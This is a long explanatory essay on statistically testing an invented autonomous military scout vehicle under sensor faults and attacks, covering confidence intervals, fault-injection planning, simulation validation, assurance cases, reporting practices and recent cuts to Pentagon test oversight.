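For 90 successes in 100 runs, the Wilson interval is about 83 to 94 per cent. For 54 it is about 44 to 63 per cent, so a buyer who requires 60 per cent under drift can't tell from these runs whether the scout meets the requirement. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many runs. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is unreliable when the success rate is near 0 or 100 per cent. If all 100 runs succeed, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval still extends from about 96 to 100 per cent.

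The interval accounts only for chance in which missions the team sampled, not for an unrealistic fault or a flawed simulation. It is also valid only if the runs differ. The Department of Defense points out that repeating identical conditions gives some information about variability but doesn't show how a system performs across the conditions it will meet. In a simulator with no random variation, running one mission 100 times gives no more information than running it once.

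The team can measure the drop in performance more precisely if it runs the same 100 missions twice, once with the fault and once without.

| Same 100 missions (invented) | Succeeds with drift | Fails with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds intact | 52 | 38 |
| Fails intact | 2 | 8 |

The 60 missions with the same result in both runs don't affect the difference. Of the rest, 38 turn from success to failure and 2 go the other way, so the drop is $(38-2)/100 = 0.36$. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary between repeated tests, is

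$$\frac{1}{100}\sqrt{38 + 2 - \frac{(38-2)^2}{100}} = 0.052.$$

If the two sets of missions had been unrelated, it would have been

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{100} + \frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{100}} = 0.058.$$

Pairing gives only a modest saving here, since unpaired missions would need about 125 runs of each kind for the same precision. It helps much more when most missions end the same way both times, as they usually do with two versions of the same software. In field tests, the team should also vary which run comes first, or ruts left by the first run could make every second run harder.

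### Showing that something rarely happens

For a broken safety constraint, the team may want to claim that the rate is below some limit. Suppose the scout loses its radio and never enters forbidden ground in any of its runs. If the true rate of violations were 5 per cent, the chance of 59 clean runs in a row would be

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048.$$

That is just under 5 per cent, so 59 clean runs are enough to claim a rate below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With 58 runs the chance is 5.1 per cent, which is too high.

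The cost grows quickly if the team wants the same claim for every fault.

| Faults covered (invented scout) | Clean runs needed | Time at ten minutes a run, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| One fault | 59 | 10 hours |
| All 32 single faults | 1,888 | 13 days |
| The 131 states on the team's list | 7,729 | 54 days |
| All single faults and all 448 pairs | 28,320 | 197 days |

Even if all 1,888 runs are clean, they support only a separate claim about each of the 32 faults. If every fault had a true violation rate of 5 per cent, there would be about an 80 per cent chance that at least one passed by luck. To be 95 per cent confident in all 32 claims at once, the team would need 126 clean runs per fault, or 4,032 in total.

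A plan of 93 runs that allows one violation supports the same claim as a plan of 59 that allows none, but the team has to choose between them before testing starts. If it chooses the 59-run plan, sees a violation at run 40 and then switches to the longer plan, it has given itself two chances to pass. If engineers change the software to fix a violation, the team has to restart the count from zero.

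A 5 per cent limit is also rather high for driving into a minefield. Establishing a limit of 1 per cent takes 299 clean runs. Sparrow and colleagues note that the military fields systems containing explosives only after analysis has put the chance of catastrophic failure below about one in a million or one in ten million, and that no feasible test could establish such a low rate. For the scout, establishing a limit of one in a million would take about three million clean runs, or 57 years at ten minutes each.

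### Why a larger sample doesn't solve the problem

All these figures apply to a stated scenario. Sparrow and colleagues argue that testers can't produce one overall score for a complex autonomous system by sampling across all scenarios, as a pollster samples a population. A random sample could represent the possible combinations of machine state, surroundings, mission and training data only if testers drew it in proportion to how often each combination will occur in service, and those proportions are probably unknown. If the system keeps learning after delivery, even the states it could reach are hard to predict.

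A larger sample does not help, because the unknown proportions affect the answer as much as the runs do. The scout scored 0.88 at a drift of 0.1 metres every ten seconds, 0.41 at 3 metres and 0.71 at 100 metres. If 80 per cent of real drifts were of the slowest kind and the other two kinds made up 10 per cent each, its average score would be

$$0.8 \times 0.88 + 0.1 \times 0.41 + 0.1 \times 0.71 \approx 0.82.$$

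If 80 per cent were of the middle kind instead, the average would be 0.49. A million more runs would measure the three scores almost perfectly but would not change this gap.

The average is even less useful when an attacker can set the drift. An attacker has no reason to spread attacks evenly, and one who finds out that 3 metres works best will use it every time, so the relevant score is then 0.41. That score is also an average, over 100 missions, and an attacker who can choose when to attack might wait for the missions that pass closest to the field. For attacks, the team should report the lowest score among the options an attacker could realistically use. It should measure that score again with fresh runs, because the lowest of many noisy scores is probably low partly by chance.

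Sparrow and colleagues propose replacing an overall score with an assurance argument built from all the available evidence. This would include scores for particular scenarios, analysis of the design, simulations and records of how the software reached its decisions. They cite explosives, flight safety and medical devices as fields that already approve systems nobody can test exhaustively.

Those precedents show that authorities will accept this kind of argument, but not that the evidence for autonomous software will be good enough. A detonator can fail in fewer unexpected ways than a route planner can. Sparrow and colleagues write, about teams of people and machines, that no theory yet exists for assessing the quality of decisions beyond a specific scenario. A commander who asks for the scout's overall chance of success will therefore get a list of answers, each for a particular set of conditions.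 This is less convenient than a single number, but a single number would depend on someone's guess about how common each set of conditions is.

### Searching for the edge of failure

Since the team can't sample everything, it makes sense to look for the places where behaviour changes. The Department of Defense recommends boundary testing, which concentrates on regions where a small change in conditions produces a large change in the result. For the scout's drifting receiver, a boundary search could go as follows:

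1. The team picks the conditions to vary and their ranges, such as the speed of the drift and the scout's distance from the bend when the drift starts.
2. It spreads a first batch of simulated missions widely across those ranges.
3. It fits a surrogate model to the results. This is a quick formula that predicts the score between the points already tested.
4. It chooses the next points where the predicted score changes fastest, or where the prediction is least certain.
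5. It runs those missions, refits the surrogate and repeats until it has located the edge closely enough.
6. It tries a few points on each side of the edge with the real vehicle.

The scout's severity curve already shows one edge between drifts of 0.1 and 1 metre, where the decision shortfall passes the programme's limit of 0.10. The team tries 0.3 metres and finds a shortfall of 0.09, then tries 0.55 metres and finds 0.14. These two extra points narrow the edge to between 0.3 and 0.55 metres.

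Each of those points needs many runs, though. With 100 runs each for the software and the reference decision-maker, the standard error of the shortfall is about 0.04, so the team couldn't reliably tell 0.09 from 0.14 and might search in the wrong direction. With 2,000 runs each, the standard error falls to about 0.01. That many runs is feasible only in simulation, so the result depends on how accurate the simulation is.

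Boundary search may also never find a small pocket of failures surrounded by successes, because it follows the edges between good and bad results. Sparrow and colleagues warn that no general theory predicts which conditions will trigger behaviour the designers never expected, or how large the regions of such conditions are. If a pocket covers 1 per cent of the tested range, 300 random points have about a 95 per cent chance of hitting it, but if it covers 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. The team should keep adding some random points throughout the search and not take a smooth surrogate as evidence that no pockets exist.

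### Letting each result choose the next fault

The team can test drift speeds between two values, but it needs a different method to choose which subsystem to degrade next, because a broken camera and a corrupted map aren't points on a scale. An early example is DriveFI, a tool from 2019. Jha and colleagues used it to find 561 safety-critical faults, whereas weeks of random fault injection had found none.

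The comparison is still a good argument for guided search, but it is too old to show much about how safe today's self-driving software is. The 561 faults were found by a search, so they don't show how often such faults would occur on the road. Weeks of random injection produced no failures, so a team that had relied on it alone might have concluded that the software was safe.

*Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) plans tests for data-centre computers that train AI models and try to repair themselves. It uses a map of how faults spread between the hardware, the firmware that monitors it, the management software that diagnoses problems and the software that orders repairs. Each arrow on the map is a route by which a fault in one part can affect another. For the oldest of three designs, the map is based on 72,550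 repair tickets from four years, and an arrow connects two parts if they appeared together in at least 50 tickets.

The method then repeats a short cycle. It lists candidate tests by combining six classes of fault with every part on the map, and gives each one a score:

$$\text{score} = 0.4 \times \text{past frequency} + 0.3 \times \text{reach} + 0.3 \times \text{untested share}.$$

Reach is the share of all parts that the fault could affect, directly or through other parts. The untested share is the share of the fault's route that earlier tests have not covered. The team runs the test with the highest score, marks the arrows that the fault followed and recalculates the scores. If the fault spreads somewhere unexpected, the team adds a new arrow and up to two new tests to explore it.

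For the invented scout, a silently wrong map tile might rate 0.2 for frequency, 0.6 for reach and 1.0 for untested share, which gives a score of 0.56. A lost radio might rate 0.9, 0.2 and 0.25, for a score of about 0.50. The team therefore tests the map tile first, although that fault is much rarer. After that test, the map tile's untested share drops to zero and its score to 0.26, so the radio is next.

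The existing test plans for the three designs had 233, 459 and 384 tests but covered only 21 to 25 per cent of the arrows, because each test checked one layer at a time. In simulation, the adaptive method covered every arrow with 10, 12 and 9 tests. Most of this improvement came from allowing tests that cross layers, rather than from choosing them adaptively. For the two newer designs, picking such tests at random typically covered every arrow after 14 and 11 tests, two more than the adaptive method needed in each case. A team with little time should therefore make sure its list includes faults that spread between subsystems before it works on the order of the tests.

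The simulation also could not produce surprises, which are the main reason to adapt, because it used old tickets and design documents to infer where a fault would go. When Kulkarni and colleagues ran four of the tests on real hardware, all four confirmed the predicted routes, and three revealed behaviour that the map had missed. In one, a fault made sensors disappear instead of giving bad readings, and the health checker did not detect this because it only checked sensors that were still reporting. In another, a monitor accepted a false temperature alarm without comparing it with the actual reading. A vehicle with a dead lidar or a drifting receiver could fail in similar ways.

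Four tests are too few to show that the whole map is right, and one of the paper's figures looks wrong. The paper reports that one pair of parts appeared together in 80,493 tickets, which is more than the total number of tickets. Covering an arrow once also doesn't test other severities or onset times. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the method would work for autonomous vehicles, but they did not test it on any. A new vehicle has no repair history, and past frequency is a poor guide to what an attacker will do. The scout's team could use the mission-impact ratings from its risk assessment instead.

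### Combining many simulated runs with few live ones

Methods that cover many conditions simplify them, and the most accurate tests are slow and expensive, so the Department of Defense advises testers to alternate between the two. Testers start with large batches of simulated runs on single components, such as a camera and its image recogniser. They use the results to choose a few accurate tests, compare the two sets of results and then move on to larger parts of the system. If the results disagree, the cause is usually a flaw in the simulation, so the testers fix it and repeat the large batch.

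The department also advises against using accurate tests on conditions where the system is already known to fail or to succeed easily. This is sensible if the knowledge is sound. But if that knowledge comes only from the simulation, the team would never discover that the simulation is too optimistic in those conditions. The team should therefore do a few live runs where the simulation predicts easy success.

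To get a single score from both kinds of run, the team should not simply add them together. Suppose the scout succeeds in 1,160 of 2,000 simulated missions with the drift, a score of 0.58, and in 20 of 40 live ones, a score of 0.50. The pooled score would be 0.578, so the live runs would hardly count. It is better to use them to measure the simulation's error. The team recreates the same 40 missions in the simulator, where the scout succeeds in 23. In four missions it succeeds only in simulation, and in one it succeeds only live. The simulation is therefore too optimistic by $3/40 = 0.075$, and the corrected score is

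$$0.58 - 0.075 = 0.505.$$

The standard error of the corrected score is about 0.056, compared with 0.079 for the 40 live runs alone, so the simulation makes 40 live runs about as informative as 80. Increasing the simulated runs from 2,000 to 2 million would barely reduce the error, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 40 comparisons. With only five disagreements, the standard error is itself a rough estimate. The method also requires the team to draw the 40 missions at random from the same range as the 2,000. Live runs chosen because they are near the edge of failure can reveal flaws in the simulation, but they belong in a separate group.

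A simulation that matches the healthy scout may still be inaccurate for a damaged one. For example, its receiver model may omit the small changes in signal strength that accompany counterfeit signals in practice. The team therefore needs to compare simulated runs with live ones for each type of degradation it wants to report results for. If live runs of some fault are too dangerous, the team can make the comparison with a milder version and state that its results for the severe one are extrapolated.

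The comparison between simulated and live runs should include more than the final score. The Department of Defense recommends checking the spread of the results as well as the average, and using the vehicle's actual software in the simulator where possible. Suppose the scout takes 80 seconds on average to detect the drift, both in simulation and live, and has 100 seconds before the error becomes too large. If detection times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 seconds in simulation and 30 seconds live, the scout will almost never be late in simulation but will be late in about one live run in four.

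The department warns that decision software designed to run in real time may behave unrealistically in a simulator that runs faster. The team should therefore test faults that degrade the scout's main computer on the same type of computer at normal speed, even though this allows far fewer runs.

A handful of live runs would reveal only large errors in the simulation, so finding no disagreement does not prove that the simulation is accurate. The team should decide beforehand how much error it can accept. If live and simulated results disagree in about one mission in eight, it takes roughly 50 paired missions to show that the scores differ by less than 0.10, and that number is enough only if the results agree on average.

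### When an update makes earlier results invalid

An old result still applies after a software update if the update could not have affected the decisions in those runs. If the team changes the font on the patrol's display, the scout's driving scores still hold, but the team would have to retest how quickly the patrol notices a warning. Retraining the image recogniser can change its response to any image, so the team would need new runs for every score that depended on the camera.

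The cases in between depend on how well the software keeps its parts separate. The Department of Defense recommends isolating safety-critical code so that changes elsewhere need only limited testing. It also warns that modular designs can hide growing dependencies between components. A new video compressor on the scout might never touch the steering code, but it could heat the main computer and slow down obstacle detection. The update would invalidate the overheating results first, while the healthy scout still passed every test. Sparrow and colleagues describe an earlier version of Directive 3000.09 that addressed a similar risk by requiring plans to identify any new operating states after an update, so that testers could target them in repeat tests.

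Those repeat tests need fewer runs if the team saved the original missions. Suppose it runs the updated software on the same 100 drift missions and the score rises from 0.54 to 0.62, with nine missions newly successful and one newly failed. Comparing the two versions mission by mission gives a standard error of 0.031 and a 95 per cent interval of 0.02 to 0.14, so the improvement is probably real. If each version had run on a separate, unrelated set of 100 missions, the standard error would be 0.070 and the interval would include zero. The team would then need more than 500 runs of each version to match the precision of the paired comparison. It should also examine the one new failure, because the update may have introduced a fault even though the average score rose.

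If developers see the same 100 missions after every update, they will end up tuning the software to them. The saved missions are still useful for spotting new errors, but the team needs fresh ones to estimate the score. The claims based on 59 clean runs take the most work to keep up to date. Forty clean runs on the old software and 19 on the new count as 59 only if the change was irrelevant to the constraint. With monthly updates, repeating all 1,888 single-fault runs would take nearly half of every month, so most of the repeats have to be simulated.

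Results can also become outdated without an update to the system. The opponent may find a new attack, or the army may send the scout to a country with different terrain. Some systems keep learning in service, and the Department of Defense regards any test result for these as a snapshot. Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which may be sensible in a forest but would be a mistake on a dirt track. Sparrow and colleagues suggest letting such systems learn in the field but act on what they learn only after someone has examined it. Testers would then have a fixed version to test, but the vehicle would adapt more slowly to a new attack.

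## Reporting the results to developers, commanders and officials

Readers of a test report use it to make different decisions. An engineer decides what to repair. A patrol leader decides whether to send the vehicle and when to take over. An acquisition official decides whether to buy it, and a legislator decides whether to keep funding it. The same 100 runs can inform all these decisions, but the results need to be reported differently to each reader.

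In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, Tate (2021) objects to the common advice to "build in" trust when designing autonomous systems, because different people need different things. Commanders and buyers need assurance, which is enough justified confidence to authorise the system's use in a stated setting. Operators need to rely on the system to the right degree, which also depends on training and on the controls. Tate says the Pentagon's goal with Congress is to justify the funding, and its goal with the public is to have them believe that the system serves national security within acceptable ethical limits. Those two goals describe what the Pentagon wants from its audiences, but legislators also need evidence that could justify refusing the money.

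### What each reader needs

Developers need to know which step of the cycle failed and how to reproduce the failure, so "fails under navigation drift" is too vague to guide a repair. For the invented scout vehicle, an entry could read: "The route software ignored a conflict between the receiver and the inertial sensor. With the true position restored, the vehicle stayed on the track in 19 of 20 replays." The team should attach the saved mission, the size and start time of the drift, the software and file versions, and the settings that make the simulator's random events repeat exactly. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), usually cited as DoD Instruction 5000.98, requires programme managers to track deficiencies and vulnerabilities, keep a separate record of the simulation's limitations, and hold regular review meetings.

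Operators need to know what the machine will do when a part fails. Under Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense has testers evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance range. The scout's team can measure this by describing a fault to a patrol, asking what the vehicle will do and then running the mission. If patrols are right nine times in ten about a lost radio but three times in ten about a drifting receiver, their handbook should cover the drift in more detail.

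Operators also need a sign for taking over that they can see, such as the camera showing the track to the right of where the map puts it. An instruction to take over when the position error exceeds 10 metres is useless, because nobody in the patrol can see the error. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommends that programme offices work out performance measures with testers and operators early and keep revising them. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) notes that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operation.

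Acquisition officials need to know the remaining risk, meaning what can still go wrong, how often and with what consequences. They also need the scope statement, so they don't mistake an untested state for a safe one. The split between lost capability and decision shortfall helps them decide where to spend money. Legislators and the public need to know whether the vehicle does its job and what the army will do about its failures, in a form the army can release.

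### One row of the report

A results table for the scout has one row per scenario. The row for the silent navigation fault is shown here with each column on its own line. The figures are invented.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Position drifts one metre east every ten seconds, from mid-climb to the end of the run; daylight, dry track, one vehicle, current software |
| Runs | 100 simulated missions, each run intact and with the drift; 40 of them, chosen at random, repeated live with the drift |
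| Mission score | 0.54 with the drift (95 per cent interval 0.44 to 0.63); 0.90 intact (0.83 to 0.94) |
| Lost capability | 0.20 (about 0.10 to 0.30) |
| Decision shortfall | 0.21 (about 0.08 to 0.34), compared with 0.05 when intact |
| Detection | Drift flagged in 90 of 100 runs, after 80 seconds on average; the position error reaches its 10-metre limit after 100 seconds |
| Safe-state behaviour | 29 aborts, all ending in a stop and a radio message, 12 of them needless; forbidden field entered in 14 runs |
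| Confidence in the simulation | Moderate: in the 40 paired missions, 23 simulated and 20 live successes; no live comparison at night or at other drift speeds |

The row needs to list the 14 entries into the field separately because the mission score doesn't show them. "Moderate" would mean little without the reason beside it, from which a reader can work out that the live score may be about 0.08 lower. The row for a drift of three metres every ten seconds, where the scout scores only 0.41, belongs directly below this one. Otherwise, an official could take 0.54 as the score for navigation faults in general.

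A commander has no use for most of these columns. The same row in three sentences could be:

> If the scout's navigation goes wrong without warning, expect it to finish about half its daytime missions and to enter forbidden ground on about one in seven. Where the enemy may be faking satellite signals, keep it away from minefields and civilians. If its camera picture stops matching its position on your map, order it to stop and steer it yourself.

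"About half" is deliberately vague because 100 runs can't support a figure as precise as "54 per cent", and because it will still be fair if the live score is somewhat lower than the simulated one. The second sentence is a recommendation, so the testers should agree it with the commander's staff. If intelligence officers believe that the enemy can choose the speed of the drift, the first sentence should use the score of 0.41 and the violation rate at that speed.

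### The argument over a single score

Officials often ask for one robustness score per system. Two invented vehicles show the difficulty.

| Mission score | Noisy navigation | Corrupted map | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.675 |
| System B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Let $w$ be the share of degraded missions in which the problem is noisy navigation. System A has the higher overall score if

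$$0.95w + 0.40(1-w) > 0.80w + 0.70(1-w), \quad \text{that is, if } w > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

If noisy navigation makes up 80 per cent of cases, A leads by 0.84 to 0.78. As with the scout's average over drift speeds, more test runs would not settle which system is better. If an opponent can corrupt the maps at will, B is the better choice.

Officials still have good reasons to want a single score. A contract needs a condition that a vehicle either meets or doesn't, and a committee comparing ten programmes can't read ten tables of 131 rows. Fixing the score's formula in advance also limits cherry-picking, since a vendor with 131 results could otherwise advertise only the best five. If testers don't give an overall score, somebody else will probably average the results, which weights them all equally without anyone having decided that they should be.

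When testers rank systems, they can report the weight they gave each type of fault and the point at which the ranking would change. For example, they might write, "System B is ahead unless noisy navigation makes up more than two-thirds of cases." Officials can then debate the likely mix of faults, which they may know more about than the testers do.

Another option is to report the worst case, which suits deliberate attacks. Here B wins by 0.70 to 0.40. But adding scenarios can lower a worst-case score and never raise it, so a vendor who tests more thoroughly will tend to look worse unless every vehicle faces the same list. A scenario that is nearly hopeless for every vehicle, such as losing all its sensors, would also give them all about the same worst-case score and hide their differences.

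Setting a pass mark for each scenario gives a single verdict without weights. If the mark is 0.60 for both faults, B passes and A fails. The buyer has to decide beforehand whether the score itself or the lower end of its interval must reach the mark. With 70 successes in 100 runs, the lower end for B is 0.604, so B would just pass, but one more failure would put it below the mark. It is probably most defensible to set pass marks for every scenario essential to the mission, then rank the systems that pass using stated weights.

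The figures in any such summary should measure the same thing for every system. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) suggests judging a whole system by the outcomes of set missions and a learned component by narrower measures, such as how well it recovers from faults. It also suggests that measures suited to every approach may be preferable to those suited to a single class of algorithm. By that reasoning, a buyer should compare A and B on mission scores, since the accuracy of A's image recogniser is of little use in comparing them if B relies mainly on its lidar.

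### Turning results into permission

An assurance case uses the results to support a stated claim that informs a decision. In Tate's version, the argument has to show that the system will dependably do what it should and avoid undesirable behavior, and that the people who work with it will dependably use it correctly. He includes the people partly because of evidence from medicine, where software for reading scans helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinical practice it raised costs without improving detection.

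For the scout, the claim might be "this vehicle may watch roads from mapped tracks by day". Its score of 0.90 when intact supports the part of the claim about doing its job, but its 14 entries into the forbidden field contradict the part about avoiding harm. The developers can make any of three changes, each of which requires its own evidence. They can repair the software, add the safety monitor that reduced those entries to 3 but also slightly reduced the number of completed missions, or narrow the claim to areas where nobody is likely to fake satellite signals.

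The amount of evidence needed depends on who has to be convinced and what could go wrong. A safety officer who lets the scout onto an empty test range needs less evidence than a commander who sends it past a village. The main weakness of an assurance case is that its writers usually want it to succeed. They should therefore state which result would defeat each claim, and somebody outside the programme should try to find that result.

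Task-based certification permits one task at a time under stated conditions, much as a pilot needs a separate qualification to fly on instruments. The scout could be approved to watch roads by day long before it is approved to cross a village at night. A useful machine can therefore enter service early and take on more tasks as evidence accumulates. But a human licence relies on people applying what they have learned to slightly different situations, which software may not be able to do. The certificate should therefore also list the degradations that suspend it, and the vehicle or the patrol must be able to recognise them.

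Civil aviation has a practical model for known faults. Regulators approve a master list for each aircraft type, which states what equipment may be out of order at departure and under which conditions. Each airline then draws up its own minimum equipment list, which can be stricter than the master list but not looser. A list for the scout could begin like this:

| Fault known before departure (invented scout) | May it leave? | Condition or reason |
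|---|---|---|
| Lidar dead | Yes | Daylight only, below 1.6 metres a second |
| Satellite receiver switched off | Yes | Daylight only, with landmarks along the whole route |
| Radio dead | No | It couldn't report what it sees |
| Recogniser file fails its integrity check | No | The crew must first load a verified file |

A patrol can use such a list without knowing any statistics. But two faults that are acceptable separately may not be acceptable together. Without the lidar and the receiver, the scout would depend on its camera for both steering and position, so the list should forbid that pair unless the team has tested it. The list also doesn't help with silent faults, which nobody knows about at departure, or with damage that occurs on the way. Those cases depend on the vehicle's own decisions, so the evidence has to come from the test results.

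### What the American rules require

Under Instruction 5000.98, the Department of Defense requires operational and live-fire testers to report on each event in the programme's test strategy, though they may combine several events in one report. Each report must cover the test conditions, data collection method, limitations, data, simulation results, evaluation and actionable recommendations. It goes to the head of the military service and the programme manager in time for the decision it is meant to support. If required data are missing or corrupted, the test isn't complete unless DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, waives the requirement.

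DOT&E also receives the report if the programme is on its oversight list, and must then analyse the evidence independently. It sends its analysis to the defence secretary's office, the official who decides on the programme and the congressional defence committees, among others. A major defence programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production until the secretary and the committees have DOT&E's report on its initial operational test. This gives the testers influence over major programmes, but a small scout vehicle would probably cost too little to count as one.

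The required contents don't distinguish between lost capability and bad decisions, so the scout's team would have to add that distinction. Manual 5000.101 doesn't add this requirement, because its paragraph on reporting only refers readers to the instruction and another manual.

The manual requires model cards and data cards in the test strategy. A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and lists its intended uses, limitations and measured performance under various conditions. A data card describes where a dataset came from, how people collected and labelled it, what it is for, and which choices affect the model's performance. The cards for the scout's recogniser might show that it finds 93 per cent of ditches by day and 70 per cent at dusk, and that its training images included no snow.

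These cards would help a tester choose scenarios, but they describe only models and their data. The scout's hand-written route software, which turns towards the forbidden field, would not have a card. The definition of a model card also allows results with damaged inputs but does not mention them. The scout's team should add such results, for example the share of ditches found when the camera mount is bent by five degrees.

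### How reports mislead

A report can mislead even if every number in it is correct. Suppose the buyer requires a score of 0.60 under drift, and the scout has completed 54 of 100 missions. If the team reviews the failures and discards 12 of them as invalid because of wind, radio trouble or operator error, the score rises from 0.54 to 0.61 (54 out of 88). Some of those exclusions may be justified, but a team that looks for invalid runs only among the failures raises the score with every run it discards.

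Faults that never took effect have a similar result. If the injection tool fails in 20 of 100 runs, those runs really test a healthy scout, and the expected score is

$$0.8 \times 0.54 + 0.2 \times 0.90 \approx 0.61.$$

A team can fix both problems by reporting how many runs it planned, started and excluded, why it excluded any, and in how many the fault took effect.

Percentages of normal performance can make a poor system look good. The scout keeps 60 per cent of its score under drift. A vehicle that scores 0.50 when healthy and 0.48 under drift keeps 96 per cent, so its maker could advertise it as far more robust, even though it completes fewer missions than the scout in both conditions.

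Readers can also take "no violations observed" to mean that violations are very rare. After ten clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Coloured charts can mislead too, because a green cell may stand for 0.61 or 0.99. Instruction 5000.98 requires the test lead to record and sign any revision of the approved plan, and DOT&E must agree to it for programmes on its list. These rules offer some protection against convenient changes, but only if DOT&E has enough people to review them.

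### Pressure on independent testers

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after scandals over poor testing, including malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The defense secretary's May 2025 memorandum cut the office sharply, though the size of the cut depends on what one counts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a cut from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reports a cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members.

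The secretary cited redundant and non-essential functions and savings of 300 million dollars a year as reasons for the decision. Defense News' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025) reports that unnamed sources attributed it partly to concern over the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the administration's missile defence project.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The remaining staff told the auditors they had more programmes to cover, programmes outside their expertise, or both. The staff also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract with IDA, the research institute where Tate, Porter and Sparrow studied how to test autonomy.

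Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that staff had pointed to gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and counterfeit satellite signals. The office also lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. But it set up new cyber and space units, which grew faster than most of the others, and total staffing was back up to 45 positions by September 2025.

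The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year. Some programmes left it for ordinary reasons, such as completed testing or cancellation. But DOT&E has to report independently only on listed programmes, so if one is removed while it still needs testing, nobody outside the service has to report on it. In February 2026 the list included just 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for prototypes and rapid fielding. Staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests. New autonomous vehicles may well be acquired through it.

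The audit is good evidence that oversight has weakened, but not that weapons have become worse. Much of what it found about the consequences came from staff who had more work after losing colleagues. Military Times noted that GAO had found a risk but no confirmed case of an undetected problem reaching troops. But fewer people are looking for such problems, so the lack of confirmed cases isn't very reassuring. Former officials told Defense One in 2025 that the office's second opinions might suffer but that safety might not. The services still test their own weapons.

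Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal year 2026 by requiring the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its duties. The Warren letter, dated 12 August 2026, argues that the department is not meeting this requirement and urges it to reverse the cuts. GAO made no formal recommendations but asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programmes and whether the department needs its own store of test data.

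Foreign buyers also now depend more on what they learn about unfinished tests. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which manages American arms sales to other governments, no longer requires special approval for major equipment that has not sufficiently completed operational testing. It now relies on communication by the agencies handling the sale.

### Secrecy about weaknesses

A full report on the scout would help an attacker. It would show that a drift of three metres every ten seconds does more damage than one of ten metres, which the attacker might otherwise need months to find out. But if the team keeps the whole result secret, the patrol won't know when to take over, and legislators may pay for more vehicles with the same fault.

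On 30 July 2026, DOT&E's director restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports on weapons testing to readers with a military access card (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). The department argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified details into precise profiles of American weaknesses. Warren replied that hiding reports on malfunctions could lead to deaths and waste billions.

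The department's concern is reasonable in principle, since details that are harmless separately can be revealing together. But it is a weak reason to withdraw old reports, because the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has already put copies in a public archive (POGO, 2026). It is a stronger reason to withhold future reports, since no copies of those are public.

The law limits the department's use of this argument. The Warren letter quotes a provision that requires DOT&E, when a report is classified or otherwise restricted, to give Congress an unclassified version without distribution controls. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes a further legal obligation to publish the annual reports online.

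Testers can make an unclassified version easier to release by separating results from methods of attack while they write. For the scout, the public version could be:

> The vehicle completed 90 of 100 simulated missions when intact and about half when its navigation failed without warning. In some of the failed missions, it entered areas it had been ordered to avoid. The army will not use it near civilians until the developer has corrected this and independent testers have repeated the simulations.

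The restricted version should contain the drift speeds, the limits of the plausibility check and the places where the scout is easiest to mislead. The patrol's handbook should include the warning signs and the order to stop, but not the method of attack.
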